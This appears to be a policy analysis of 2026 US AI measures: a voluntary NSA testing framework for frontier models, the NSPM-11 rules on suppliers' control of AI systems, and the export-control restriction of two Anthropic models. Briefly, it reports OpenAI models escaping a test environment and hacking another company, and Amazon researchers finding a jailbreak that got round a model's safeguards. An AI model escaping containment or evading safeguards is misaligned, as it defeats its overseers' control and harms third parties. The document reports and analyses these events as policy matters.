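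Testing a model on its own may also underestimate what it can do. Vinh Nguyen, writing with Ferren for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that a model with unremarkable test results can become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and lets it work without supervision. He would therefore assess the whole system. But a broad definition would require more testing, and few people are qualified to do it.

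The order makes no exception for open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework completed in August exempts them by limiting the term to closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines.

### The voluntary framework and the 30 days

Under the framework, a developer would be able to:

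- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protection for the company's secrets and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that receive early access.

The 30 days therefore run before the release to trusted partners. Many reports, including JURIST's, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter and the introduction to the Atlantic Council's comments, shortened this to 30 days before public release. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) still described previews "before they are released to the public". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) calls such accounts mistaken, unless they define "the public" in an unusual way.

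The shortened version leaves out the delay for defenders such as power companies, which might have to wait until the government's early-access period ends before using the model on their own software. The public would usually wait longer. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that general release typically follows a period of use by partners, and the order sets no limit on that period.

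Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order also does not cover a company that releases a model to the public without first giving it to trusted partners. The government would presumably want its access before that release, and the shortened version would then be right.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, advance clearance or permit to develop or release an AI model. Axios reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language. The May draft already contained it, so they must have won it before the final negotiations.

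The clause only prevents officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licensing regime. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the clause does not limit them. Sacks later overstated its effect when he wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. Just Security doubts that Trump conceded much, because he had invoked no statute that would have supported compulsory licensing and the courts would have stopped it.

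### An imagined model

Suppose a fictional company called Alder is training a model, Alder 5, that can write exploits about as well as Mythos could in April. Alder wants to give the model to trusted partners on 1 April of the following year and to the public two months later. The steps below are based only on the text of the order.

In early February, Alder chooses to ask whether Alder 5 is a covered frontier model, though no rule requires it to. The NSA needs a working version of the model for its tests, but the terms for handing one over at this stage are unsettled. The order's protections for confidentiality and intellectual property appear only in the later provision on access to models already found to be covered.

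The government decides the answer. It also decides whether to show Alder the results, because it has to share assessments only "as appropriate". Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that there is no deadline for the decision. There is also no procedure for appeal if Alder thinks the NSA has overestimated the model. If the government hasn't answered by the end of March, Alder must either postpone its release or go ahead without an answer.

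If the NSA answers on 1 March that Alder 5 is covered, Alder then chooses whether to give the government access, and for how long. If it offers the full 30 days, access runs from 2 March to 1 April. It is unclear what officials may do with the model in that time. They could use it to find and repair flaws in federal networks, which Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council counts among the main benefits, or study how to use it against foreign networks. The order does not require them to report their findings to Alder. It is also unclear whether Alder may let outside testers use the model during March. Mowshowitz fears that even the British government's AI Security Institute would have to wait.

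Alder and the government choose the trusted partners together. Alder proposes 40 organisations, and officials object to two because they are foreign. The order directs the two sides to "collaborate" but does not specify who decides if they disagree, what makes an organisation eligible, or how quickly officials must respond. Since the framework is voluntary, Alder could include all 40 unless some other law prevented it.

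Alder alone decides to release the model to the public on 1 June, three months after the government first received it. The order does not require the company to wait, even if testing is unfinished or officials think the model's safeguards are too weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently override the government's concerns, but would know that it risked retaliation. A company in Alder's position would bear in mind that on 12 June, before the testing process existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

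### A label that developers cannot refuse

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objects that the arrangement is only partly voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The NSA can designate a model without the developer's agreement, using tests that the developer cannot see or contest.

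This is a correct reading of the text, but the label alone imposes no duty. A company whose model is covered may still refuse access and release the model the next day. The NSA can hardly test a model before release unless the developer supplies it, so in practice an early determination usually needs the company's cooperation too. After release, the NSA could more easily designate a model against its maker's wishes, but by then it would be too late for the 30-day preview.

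The greater pressure to volunteer comes from outside the order. Caleb Withers, another commentator at the Center for a New American Security, notes that developers will remember Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation when they decide whether to take part. Companies that want federal contracts have a further reason to do so. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026) lists a better position in government purchasing among the benefits. Mowshowitz goes further and calls the order a de facto licensing requirement.

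Developers might also join for their own reasons. Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government process could solve a coordination problem among them. A company that delays a release for testing loses time to its rivals, but less if they all accept the same delay. The leading developers were already used to giving the government early access through their agreements with CAISI. High participation therefore would not prove that the government had coerced anyone.

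Chilukuri has the opposite complaint, that the framework is too voluntary. If a company builds the equivalent of a cyber weapon and can choose whether to involve the government, national security depends on that company's judgement and goodwill. The order makes no provision for a developer that declines. A legally binding one would need a statute, and Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress for one in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

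### A secret threshold

Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, therefore objected that researchers would not know whether the model they were training fell under the order. He called the secrecy "egregious". *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that outsiders could not check whether the NSA treated companies consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress.

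Hickok also gives the best reason for classification, which is that a published benchmark could show adversaries what exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers who knew the questions might also train their models to do well or badly on them, which would make the scores useless.

But these reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps some results, not the whole process. Sanders notes that evaluators often keep questions secret while publishing their methods and findings, including on cyber risks. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model through an online portal. Developers could learn their models' scores without seeing the questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, describes a similar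 process, "against which industry may assess their models". The order itself gives companies no right to use the tests this way.

Secrecy continued after the deadline. The White House decided to share the finished framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered.

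### The NSA in place of a civilian body

CAISI had tested frontier models for two years, but the order does not mention it. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security calls its absence from the leadership "a mystery" and thinks putting an intelligence agency in charge may discourage allies from adopting American technology. Ropes & Gray expects particular trouble for foreign developers, whose governments may object if they submit a model to an American spy agency.

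The arguments for using the NSA are its expertise, which Remler does not dispute, and its access to secrets about foreign hacking. Biden had also assigned classified tests to the NSA, but alongside a civilian institute. Hammond would have preferred a similar division of work, with CAISI running the process and publishing reports, and the NSA contributing a confidential annex. That seems better for trust abroad, provided CAISI can publish. But Hickok cites news reports from days after the signing that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public assessments of models.

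The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects the tests to give the United States an intelligence advantage by showing what frontier models can do in an attack before their public release. Mowshowitz worries that a spy agency may put its own needs before those of other defenders. The requirement to consult CISA and the National Cyber Director provides some balance, but neither can overrule the NSA's director.

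If the director both sets the threshold and applies it, nobody outside the government can catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already hold Pentagon contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is a drawback when the government has at most 30 days with a model.

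### Risks outside the tests

The benchmarks measure only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also passed the cyber threshold. The same is true of a model prone to act against its developers' intentions, a danger often called loss of control.

Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council defends the order's narrow scope on the grounds that cyber risks are more immediate and bear directly on national security. Mythos had given officials concrete evidence of those risks. The government also had another way to test for other dangers, since CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers already covered biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This is a reasonable answer on biological risk, but it leaves developers dealing with two agencies, and deBlanc-Knowles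 expects confusion about which to approach for what.

It is less convincing on loss of control, because the order's timetable depends on when a model is released. Companies use their best models internally, including for research, before anyone outside has them. Sanders points out that the 30-day access does not apply to such use, and that the order might even encourage companies to keep more of their models in-house. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A preview that ends just before release to partners could not be relied on to prevent an accident during the developer's own tests.

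### Discretion instead of rules

Federal regulators normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final decision, which companies can then challenge in court. The order requires none of these steps. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice. Just Security argues that the order fits a larger pattern in which the White House gains control over who receives a valuable technology, while the biggest developers help write the terms and keep smaller rivals out. The choice of trusted partners is the clearest example. Early access to a model like Mythos is worth a great deal to a software company, and the order contains no criteria for granting it.

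National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the administration's answer at a security conference in Las Vegas in August. He said formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, and that the government needed a structure that could adapt. Recent history supported his argument, since the British institute's expert-level hacking exercises had gone from unsolved to mostly solved within about a year. A test written into a regulation in early 2025 would have been badly out of date by the time the rule took effect.

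Chilson criticised the missing deadlines but thought the order might still improve on the existing situation, in which companies and officials settled such questions informally. Mowshowitz reports that the government had already vetoed some additions to the group with access to Mythos. With a written framework, a developer at least knows which officials to approach and how long the government's preview should last.

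Cairncross's argument is strong for the tests but weak for the procedure around them. Hacking benchmarks go out of date quickly, but a deadline for the NSA's answer, a way to contest a designation and published criteria for trusted partners would not. Trump could have included all three in the order without setting any technical standards. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write the criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

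## 5 June 2026: the memorandum on AI in national security

NSPM-11 concerns the AI that the government buys, builds and uses, whereas the executive order deals mainly with cybersecurity. The memorandum is dated 5 June, although some accounts give 6 June. It applies to what Trump called the "national security enterprise": the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. He addressed it to the Treasury and the State Department as well as to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

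### The four pillars

Trump divided the policy into four "pillars". Under the first, adoption, agencies must identify the missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to its use, and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Hegseth's January strategy had aimed to make new models available within 30 days of release. Trump set no specific deadline and left agencies to decide which barriers were unnecessary.

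Adaptation means starting from existing products. An agency that wants to translate intercepted phone calls should first look for a commercial or open-source speech model and adjust it. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, the agency may use a customised model or build its own, and should share the result with other agencies where possible. Trump wanted suppliers "large and small", partly to reduce the government's dependence on any one company.

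Assurance covers the quality of AI systems and the power suppliers keep over them. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that the use of AI complies with the Constitution and privacy rules.

Every system that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the White House text defines all four qualities. Suppose an intelligence unit has a program that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs:

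- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The program is reliable if it finds launchers at the required rate in clear daytime photographs, the kind its makers had in mind.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. The program is robust if it still finds most launchers under snow or in pictures from an unfamiliar camera.
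- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. The program is steerable if the unit can make it report doubtful shapes as doubtful instead of guessing.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it where necessary. The program is controllable if the unit can notice that it has started marking fuel lorries as launchers, and can then fix it or switch it off.

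None of the definitions includes a numerical threshold, so a program that misses one launcher in ten could pass or fail, depending on the testing methods that officials had to draw up by October. The definition of controllability does not require a person to approve each action. A drone that chose its own targets could meet it if operators could watch the drone and call it back. Trump left the rules for such weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy.

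The definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives a system should pursue. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses the memorandum in separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the objectives to be the commander's. That is the natural reading, but a model that follows a commander closely will also follow an improper order, so the legal limits on commanders become more important.

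### Tasks and deadlines

Trump gave agencies 90 days for the main policies and 120 days for most of the practical work:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Defence secretary | 3 September |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB director | 3 September |
| Issue a classified annex | No official named | 3 September |
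| Draw up a computing roadmap, including high-security AI facilities and a test range | President's science and technology adviser; OMB director | 3 September |
| Update purchasing so that the most advanced models from several suppliers reach staff quickly | Defence secretary; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October |
| Form security partnerships with willing AI companies | Defence and energy secretaries; Director of National Intelligence; NSA director | 3 October |
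| Start joint exchanges of AI data and models | The same four officials | 3 October |
| Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 3 October |
| Develop and introduce a training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence; defence secretary | 3 October |
| Develop a risk strategy with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; defence secretary; NSA director | 3 October |
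| Submit standard testing methods to the White House | Defence secretary, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |
| End contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy | Defence secretary; Director of National Intelligence; other agency heads | None |
| Prioritise intelligence on foreign AI, and plan how to share it with allies | Director of National Intelligence; secretary of state | None |

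The memorandum set a 90-day deadline for the computing roadmap but none for the duty to end contracts, which presumably applied at once. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) wrongly lists the roadmap among the 120-day tasks and the ending of contracts among the 90-day ones.

Some of the deadlines were much easier to meet than others. Hegseth had to issue a finished directive by 3 September, whereas the personnel director had only to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve of experts by 3 October, which might require no more than a first planning meeting. The risk strategy and the testing methods had to go to White House advisers for review before publication, so agencies could meet the October deadline for both without making either public.

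The government offers AI companies help against foreign spies through the security partnerships. It may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, join in mock attacks on a company's models, and improve the protection of data centres. Trump singled out distillation attacks, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center. Small Wars Journal compares the plan with an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, in which cleared specialists help test and protect commercial models. If that account is right, one part of the Pentagon was working closely with a company that another part had labelled a supply-chain risk.

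The reserve would consist of AI experts from outside government whom agencies could call on. Small Wars Journal predicts problems with slow security clearances, ownership of ideas, and pay that cannot match the industry's. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says companies may have to lend staff to the reserve to get government contracts. The memorandum contains no such condition, but it also does not specify how the reserve would work.

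### Control of a system after delivery

The most demanding rule for suppliers, which comes under assurance, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that staff rely on. The rule allows changes made with the government's knowledge and approval. Trump named no company, but Jack Shanahan, a retired officer who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, had no doubt that the provisions on suppliers came from the Anthropic dispute, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

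The rule's effect depends on what "capability" means. A contract can forbid a company to switch off a system, but the company may still be able to do it. Read literally, the rule would stop agencies from relying on any model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can shut them down. Agencies would have to install copies on government machines that the supplier can't reach. However, Trump listed contractual clauses first among the acceptable means, which suggests that a binding promise would be enough. A promise is weaker protection in a crisis, because a military unit needs the system that day and a court may take months to award damages.

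A second problem is that the rule's grammar is ambiguous. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to those words. If so, no company could have the power to disable a system, even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* applies the condition to disabling, degrading and modifying alike, which is more sensible because the government might want a supplier to shut down a faulty system. But the fact sheet also leaves out "materially" and requires "prior approval", so it is stricter about small changes. It doesn't bind agencies, though officials drafting contracts may well copy its wording.

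### A supplier that cuts off access

Suppose a company runs a search tool on its own servers for an intelligence agency, under a policy that forbids tracking journalists. Its monitoring software detects what looks like such tracking, and the company suspends the agency's account. The company has then prevented the use of the system, even if it was right about the journalists, because Trump made no exception for a supplier that stops unlawful use. The agency had arguably broken the rule earlier, when it came to depend on a tool that the supplier could cut off.

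The agency could comply and still accept the ban on tracking journalists. For example, the contract could require the company to report its suspicions to the agency's lawyers and keep the service running while they investigated. The company could no longer enforce the ban by cutting off the service, but the ban would stay in the contract, and a court might later give the company a remedy.

Several accounts overlook this distinction. Crowell & Moring write that Trump ordered an end to contracts with companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", and Breaking Defense describes the provision in similar terms. Yet the public text of NSPM-11 does not require suppliers to accept every lawful use. That requirement is in Hegseth's January strategy, which covers only the Pentagon. The phrase "unnecessary barrier" in the adoption pillar more naturally refers to the government's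 own procedures, though an official might argue that it includes a supplier's usage rule.

The rule is harder to apply when the model itself refuses requests. If a company trained the model before delivery to decline certain requests, it has not interfered with a system in use, and an agency that disliked the refusals would have to negotiate for a different version. The rule also does not stop a company from letting its contract expire and declining to sell its next model, which was close to Judge Katsas's concern at the hearing in May. Trump relied on having several suppliers to address that risk.

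### A supplier that updates its safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes an arrangement that would test the rule. OpenAI lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud and with safety software that OpenAI runs itself. To verify that nobody crosses its red lines, OpenAI keeps "running and updating classifiers", programs that label requests or answers as permitted or forbidden.

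OpenAI might tighten a classifier to stop criminals from writing malware, and military analysts might then find that the model will no longer help them take apart a captured virus. OpenAI would have intended a routine safety update, but the system would be worse for the analysts. It is unclear whether this would count as "materially" modifying the system, because Trump did not define the word. The best test is probably the effect on users, because a small change to a filter can matter more to them than a new version of the model. By that test, OpenAI would have needed approval for the update.

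To avoid delays, an agency could use the contract to approve some kinds of update in advance, such as repairs to security flaws, and require the company to notify it of each one. Changes to what users can do would still need the agency's consent each time. Examining every update first would leave known flaws unrepaired while the agency decided, which would conflict with Trump's demand for secure systems.

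OpenAI's arrangement also shows how far the rule departs from the Pentagon's earlier treatment of its suppliers. OpenAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon, yet in this deployment it runs software that could block a military user. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though Anthropic said it could not access the copies of Claude on classified networks. A rule based on what suppliers are able to do, if applied evenly, would have been a bigger problem for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

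Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The law firm Ward & Berry, in its guide for contractors, *Harden It or Ship It?*, says such models are hard to reconcile with a ban on unapproved modification. This seems overstated for a copy that already runs on government machines, since changes to other copies do not affect it and its maker cannot switch it off. The greater risk is that someone tampers with the model before the agency downloads it. A contractor that supplies such a model still needs a way to prove that nobody has altered it.

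### Ending contracts, and waivers

If a supplier has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, the responsible agency head must order an end to its contracts, as far as the law permits. The duty extends to subcontracts, so it would cover a company whose model reached the Pentagon inside another firm's software, as Claude did through Palantir. The government can terminate a contract for default, by alleging that the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

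A pattern implies several incidents, and "repeatedly" seems to require even more, so one suspended account or one harmful update would probably not be enough. But a company might qualify without ever suspending an account if it kept the power to do so and refused every request to give it up. The memorandum provides no warning, hearing or appeal, though a supplier could still use any remedies available under ordinary contract law.

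The pillars are mostly instructions to agencies, such as to "accelerate AI adoption", so it is also hard to say what conduct by a company would be inconsistent with them. Ward & Berry advise contractors to treat the provisions on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance as possible grounds for termination, including when a subcontractor is at fault. Ideological bias is the most worrying of these for a supplier, because Trump did not define it in the memorandum and people with different politics would find it in different answers.

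Specialists disagreed about what the clause meant for Anthropic's lawsuits. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the clause came too late to affect them but could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court, by letting it cancel Anthropic's contracts again under the new policy. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thought this was unlikely to work and saw the clause as preparation for future disputes with any supplier. The wording would allow a second cancellation based on past conduct, because it covers companies that "have" shown a pattern. But if the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, as the California judge had found probable, a new ground for termination would not remove the First Amendment problem.

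Tillipman was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, said the policy's effect "depends on the contract you write". They are right about the rule on capability, because agencies can hardly enforce it against a supplier that has not agreed to it. Termination for convenience depends less on new contract wording, because the government can usually end a contract that way already.

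An agency head may grant a waiver to keep a supplier that the agency would otherwise have to drop, if national security requires it. The memorandum's examples include urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. A waiver lasts at most a year, and the memorandum has no provision for renewal. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. These waivers cover an agency's relationship with a company, whereas the one-year waivers under Biden exempted a particular use of AI from safety precautions.

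Breaking Defense connects the waivers with Claude Mythos, which the NSA was using despite the dispute with Anthropic. The connection is plausible, but the memorandum does not mention Mythos. A waiver lifts only NSPM-11's requirement to end contracts and could not cancel a supply-chain risk designation, which rests on separate statutes.

This duty gives the government leverage over developers that the executive order does not. A developer can decline the order's 30-day preview without penalty. Ward & Berry contrast that voluntary arrangement with the threat to contracts that followed three days later, and expect agencies to demand stronger guarantees and rights to audit suppliers. Declining a preview would not by itself breach any of the four pillars, but few developers that depend on military contracts would want to take the risk, because Hegseth might read the pillars broadly.

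### Surveillance and censorship

Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use American AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias", or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Small Wars Journal overstates these bans when it counts them among the clearest commitments to civil liberties in any American policy on AI. Unlawful surveillance was already forbidden, and "unauthorized" adds little more than a ban on staff acting without permission. Agencies could still buy and combine Americans' data wherever the law allowed. Amodei had objected to that practice, so the clause would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

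The provision also has no means of enforcement, as Small Wars Journal points out. An agency head who keeps a disfavoured supplier must report this to the White House within 30 days, but an agency that finds it has used AI to spy on people unlawfully has no equivalent duty, unless the governance policy due in September created one.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, objects to the memorandum's wording on privacy. The memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", but many legal protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Trump cannot remove those protections by leaving noncitizens out of a memorandum, and the same passage requires respect for the Constitution without limiting that requirement to citizens. But an analyst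 who relied on the memorandum alone could easily conclude that a permanent resident's data needed less care than a citizen's.

### What changed from Biden's memorandum

NSM-25 was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and Breaking Defense puts its replacement at six. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework that Biden's White House published with it. These are the main differences between the public texts:

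| Subject | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for public dangers | Voluntary tests, led by the AI Safety Institute | Dropped |
| Forbidden uses | A specific list, including removing people from nuclear decisions | Dropped in favour of a general ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Risk assessments, realistic tests and a yearly inventory | Dropped, with a new governance policy to follow |
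| Responsible officials | Chief AI officers, governance boards and privacy officials, within a human chain of command | Chain of command kept; the other posts not mentioned |
| Purchasing | Faster and simpler, with more competition | Kept, with a 120-day deadline |
| Foreign experts | Faster entry to the United States | Dropped; a reserve of outside experts added |
| Allies | Joint development of AI and shared international rules | Reduced to sharing findings about foreign threats |
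| Protecting AI companies from spies | Intelligence agencies identify threats and weak points | Kept, with more direct help for companies |
| Suppliers' control over systems | Agencies share information about contractors' risky systems | Limits on control and a duty to end contracts added |
| Reports to the White House | Yearly reports on every task for at least five years | Dropped, except for reports on supplier waivers and any that the governance policy requires |

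The old rules lapsed at once, but their replacement was not due for 90 days. Agencies had also written their own guidance under NSM-25. Trump told them to update this guidance once the new policies appeared, which implies that some of it stayed in force, but it may also have been part of the "associated guidance" he had just cancelled. Existing statutes and Directive 3000.09 applied throughout.

NSPM-11 also omits two rules from the 2024 White House framework that are less well known than the one on nuclear weapons. Agencies had to warn readers when the intelligence analysis they circulated was based solely on AI output. They also had to tell employees when AI had contributed to a decision against them, such as the refusal of a security clearance, and offer a way to dispute it where practicable. The classified annex or the governance policy could restore such rules.

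Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute tested models for dangers to the public, while the White House text of NSM-25 expressly left each agency to evaluate systems for its own national security use. Trump dropped the tests for public dangers and added a common set of methods for the agencies' evaluations. The executive order replaced the dropped tests only for hacking. Nguyen writes that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian body and that Trump brought it in-house, but the agencies' evaluations for their own use were already in-house.

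In its fact sheet, the White House justified the repeal by blaming NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The first charge has some basis, since Biden's framework required chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion". The text of NSM-25 does not support the second. Biden had asked a working group to simplify procurement for companies with little contracting experience, so that the government would have a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. Claude was for a time the only model on the Pentagon's classified network because of particular approvals and contracts.

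Trump complained about bureaucracy, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that clear safety rules help agencies move faster because "uncertainty breeds caution". CSIS, which quotes Sullivan, adds that officials often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that a list of banned uses would reassure them about everything else. If so, Trump may have slowed some cautious offices by removing the list before its replacement was ready. His complaint applies better to the precautions for high-impact uses, because they delayed the start of work.

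### How specialists read it

Michael Horowitz, who helped write Biden's policies as a Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He considers some of the changes common sense and notes that the Pentagon had already planned to revise Directive 3000.09. The text supports him on the government's aims, since both presidents told agencies to buy AI faster, hire specialists, share models and keep people accountable through the chain of command. He is less convincing on the limits on use, because Biden had prohibited agencies from using AI in specific ways and Trump removed nearly all of those prohibitions.

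Horowitz's main concern is trust. An arrangement that relies on accountable officials works only if they respect the courts and Congress, and he doubts that this administration will. The problem is greater under NSPM-11 than it would have been under NSM-25, because the new memorandum leaves more to the judgement of commanders and agency heads. He also asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

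EPIC's complaint that Trump removed guardrails was accurate on the day he signed the memorandum. EPIC is also right that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights in practice. But when EPIC says that NSPM-11 provides no replacement for the old framework, it leaves out the governance policy due in September. In June it was impossible to tell whether that policy would be as specific as Biden's list.

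Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was much more positive. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco quotes its president, Brad Carson, who called the memorandum "an important step" and praised its provisions on technical staff, secure computing, testing and autonomous weapons. The group had earlier criticised the Pentagon for failing to hire AI specialists, and Trump told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers. The praise is fair for these provisions, since most of the tasks have named officials and dates, but Carson's statement does not mention the rules that Trump repealed.

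Ward & Berry would reconcile these views by saying that Trump moved controls from central policy into contracts, testing and day-to-day management. This describes well what contractors would experience, but it does not answer EPIC, because the old and new controls protect different people. Biden's bans protected people an agency might watch or target, whereas a clause against remote shutdown protects the agency.

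Nguyen gives the best explanation of the supplier clauses. The government depends on models and computing that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", so Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage over the companies that own them. Under the memorandum, the government offers these companies contracts and help with security, threatens to end the contracts if they keep control of what they have sold, and brings in rivals so that no single company can obstruct the military. This explanation accounts for nearly everything Trump added to Biden's policy.

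Nguyen thinks the Anthropic dispute raised the questions of who controls a system once the military has it and what the military may lawfully do with it. Trump answered the first in the government's favour. On the second, he banned unlawful surveillance but did not settle who decides what is unlawful. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits and to write the main parts of the memorandum, including the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules, into the annual defence and intelligence bills. A statute would also bind the next president, who could cancel NSPM-11 without Congress. But to give the surveillance ban any new force, Congress would have to decide which practices it covers, starting with the purchase of Americans' data without a warrant.

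## June and July 2026: the government restricts two companies' models

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls let the department require a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved organisations, but the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies at the White House's request. The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, so officials had no agreed procedure for either case.

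### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

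Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Bessent on 11 June and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else, and that they sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

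Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source said that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amodei then joined three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and defended the safeguards, but did not persuade Bessent or National Cyber Director Cairncross.

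Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access. Lutnick was acting on Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Amodei realised that the letter would force the models offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What the letter required

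Anthropic now needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

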